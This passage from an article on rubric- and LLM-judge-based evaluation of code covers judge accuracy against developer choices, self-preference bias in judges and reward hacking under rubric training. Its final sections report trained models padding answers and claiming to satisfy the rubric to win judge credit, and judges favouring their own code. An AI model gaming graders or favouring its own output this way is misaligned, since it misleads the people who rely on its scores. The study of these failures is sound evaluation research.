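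Giving half a point for each changed choice makes the two kinds of judge comparable, since chance is then 50% for both. The third row of the table applies this rule to the published figures, assuming that every discarded case was a changed choice rather than an unusable answer.

| | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, consistent choices only | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Best judge, changed choices count as wrong | 60.8% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
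| Best judge, changed choices count half | 64.8% | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| Majority of three engineers | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

For edits, even the 56.1% may be due to chance. Skywork Critic, which got that score, made a consistent choice on about 285 pairs, so the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 62%. It also scored highest of 13 judges, and the highest of 13 scores would usually be above 50% even if every judge guessed at random.

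The abstract in the full paper instead compares judges with people and reports that the best judges are 12–23% behind. The human figures come from only 30 pairs in each setting. For edits, the engineers' majority matched the developer on 20 of 30 pairs, with a 95% interval of about 49–81%. The intervals are 66–93% for completion and 52–83% for chat. Only the completion interval excludes the best judge's score of 64.8%, and only narrowly.

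The comparison also favours people because the human figure is a majority vote of three engineers, while each judge is scored individually. The engineers also saw each pair in only one order, so nobody tested whether reversing it would change their answers. People probably do predict these choices better than the judges did, especially for completions, but we can't tell from the study by how much. None of the judges is newer than GPT-5, so their scores may also understate what current models can do.

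Good scores on other benchmarks did not guarantee good predictions. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges, but did no better than several general-purpose models here. An NVIDIA model scored 90.5% on the coding part of JudgeBench, a similar benchmark, but only 50.8% on the edits. A team should therefore test a judge on the kind of choice it will predict.

Mittal and colleagues also added the criteria to some of the judges' prompts. This tests the rubric indirectly, because a judge given criteria that describe what developers value should predict their choices better. On consistent choices, GPT-5 mini improved only from 62.2% to 63.8% for completions and from 53.8% to 54.4% for edits. Prometheus 2, a smaller judge, improved from 52.2% to 53.8% on edits, but its share of inconsistent or unusable answers rose from 50% to 77%. Either the criteria miss much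 of what drove the choices or the judges couldn't use them. The prompt also told judges to favour the "high" end of every scale, which developers may not always want.

The guidance in *CriterAlign*, which did improve predictions, describes how people's priorities differ from the judge's instead of just naming qualities. Li and colleagues also handle position bias separately for each criterion. Their judge compares the two programs on one criterion in both orders, and the method drops that criterion if the verdict changes. The remaining criteria still count, so a pair with a clear difference in correctness and an unclear one in style can still produce a usable result.

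### Are quick choices the right standard?

TRACE treats the developer's choice as the correct answer. This is reasonable because the developer knows what the code is for and will have to work with it. *Copilot Arena* had collected over 11,000 such choices between ten models by early 2025, and its ranking of the models differed from those of existing benchmarks. Preferences were similar across programming languages but varied a lot between kinds of task. An expert who writes one set of criteria for all tasks could easily overlook these differences.

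However, a developer may pick a completion within seconds, without running it. The shop's patch that catches every error looks tidy and stops the crash, so a busy developer might well accept it. The wrong prices would show up weeks later, and someone else might have to deal with them. In one of TRACE's examples, the developer prefers an edit with more comments and weaker error handling, while the judge prefers the more robust one. The analysis counts this as the judge's mistake, but a maintainer might agree with the judge.

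Expert criteria can cover faults that a quick reader misses, such as security holes or duplicated code that will be hard to maintain. In some projects, the experts also decide what gets merged. Their criteria are a better standard if the benchmark is meant to show which patches are safe to accept.

Untested expert criteria are only opinions about what should matter. An expert may insist on a design pattern that makes no difference to anyone who later works on the code. Experts also disagree with each other, as the graders of the student projects did, and they usually know less than the developer about the purpose of the change. Some of the disagreements between the engineers and the developer in TRACE may be due to the developer's mistakes, but others probably arose because the engineers lacked information.

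A team can separate mistakes from real preferences by showing developers what they may have missed. For the shop, the team would tell developers who chose the patch that it hides missing prices, then ask whether they would still choose it. If most change their minds, the expert criterion describes something they do value. If they understand the fault and keep the patch anyway, perhaps because the code is a throwaway script, the criterion is too strict for that setting. Checking whether developers later delete or repair the code they accepted would be slower but more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how the team words the question.

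Developers' choices seem the better starting point for a benchmark of editor suggestions, with expert criteria used to check for hidden faults. For patches to a shared repository, it is safer to start from expert criteria and test them against maintainers' decisions, because many of the people who will work with the code later have no say in the initial choice.

### When a model judges its own work

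The same model may draft the rubric, write the code and judge it. If it overlooks the requirement that a missing price should cause an error, it can leave that requirement out of the rubric, write a patch that hides the error and give the patch full marks. People can reduce this risk by correcting the rubric, but the model can still favour its own code when judging.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with criteria that leave no room for taste. They took 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming exercises, and turned 5,685 hidden tests into yes/no criteria. Twelve models wrote solutions, and the same models judged whether each solution would pass each test. Running the tests gave the right answers. They measured self-preference as follows:

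error rate = failed tests that the judge marks as passed / all failed tests

self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own code / average error rate on code from unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Self-preference ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 16.6–24.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 4.9–7.2 |
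| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6–2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. A ratio of 20 is possible only if GPT-5 passes, on average, no more than 5% of other models' failures. The ratio therefore exaggerates the practical harm, but if GPT-5 judged a benchmark comparing it with weaker models, the faults it missed would still be mainly in its own code.

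A strong model's remaining mistakes may simply be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the solutions by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, where there was no longer evidence of self-preference.

A model that misunderstands an exercise when it writes the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges, so the cause need not be favouritism. The difficulty groups can't rule this out, because they use the average accuracy of all the judges and not the blind spots of any one judge. Both causes have the same effect on a benchmark, and hiding the models' names fixes neither.

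Rubrics may reduce self-preference somewhat. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas", self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they used a rubric. Judging each criterion in a separate call produced slightly more self-preference than judging all of them together. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

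*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in medical evaluation too, by comparing how a judge ranked its own answer with how outside judges ranked it. Seven of the eight judges still showed the bias without a rubric. The paper concludes that rubric design is a poor way to control the bias. That seems right for the judges' errors on clear criteria, given the LiveCodeBench results, but vague criteria can still make the bias worse.

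Self-preference can be large enough to affect rankings. On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points too high, relative to how it scored other models and to a panel of judges. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by about the same margin on the codebase questions in *SWE Atlas*, where the judge is also a Claude model. There is no evidence that self-preference caused this lead, but rescoring a sample of both models' answers with a judge from a third company would be an inexpensive way to check.

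### What happens when models train on a rubric

A rubric that describes good work fairly well may stop doing so once someone uses it as a target. In the clearest experiments, researchers train a model by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well on the rubric more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They looked for two separate problems: judges that give credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet, and rubrics that leave out important faults.

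Researchers trained the same small model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). After every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and counted a mark as wrong if all three models on a separate panel rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong marks grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

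The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36%, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer hadn't stated. In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria should help even a strong judge.

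The stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. The panel compared a model's answers before and after medical training with that judge. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

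Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mainly rewarded adding content. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward the presence of a fact, warning or format, and less than 9% was on checking facts or avoiding faults. The model could therefore raise its score by adding material, some of it false. The evidence is correlational, and they haven't tested whether changing the weights would prevent the decline. The panel also consists of models, which may mark down long answers more than patients or doctors would.

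*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in medical consultations. Training raised the coverage of required points by 5 percentage points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that some aspects of quality declined while the total score rose. A benchmark that publishes only the total would show such a model as an improvement, so scores by heading are worth reporting too.

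Models can also learn to influence the judge directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports answers that gained credit by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. At one stage of training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of questions, so scores on those questions no longer distinguished between answers. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote the passage that met each criterion, and removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. A coding benchmark could also require quoted evidence, and not count a comment such as "all errors handled correctly".

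None of these experiments trained a model to write code. Tests would probably catch some of the damage, since a patch can't pass them just by adding claims. They would catch less of the damage to the qualities that people write rubrics to judge. A model trained on the shop's rubric might learn to call `mean_or_zero` wherever it computes an average, even in code where an empty list should cause an error.

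Several methods try to limit the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the criteria at every training step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, and it can be combined with methods that work during training. To watch for the problem, *Rubric Dropout* also has a stronger judge from another model family rescore new answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores stall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. But both judges use the same rubric, so this check can't find a missing criterion.

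A benchmark can face the same pressure without any training, because developers of coding agents adjust prompts and choose models according to their scores. Mild pressure can be harmless. In *Agentic Rubrics*, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 patches found more working code. To find where selecting by score stops helping, a team could pick the best of 2, 4, 8 and 16 patches by rubric score and have maintainers compare each winner with a randomly chosen patch, without showing them the scores. If the maintainers' preference for the winners stops growing while the scores continue to rise, the extra points no longer reflect anything the maintainers value. The team could then check the patches from that stage for criteria the rubric is missing.
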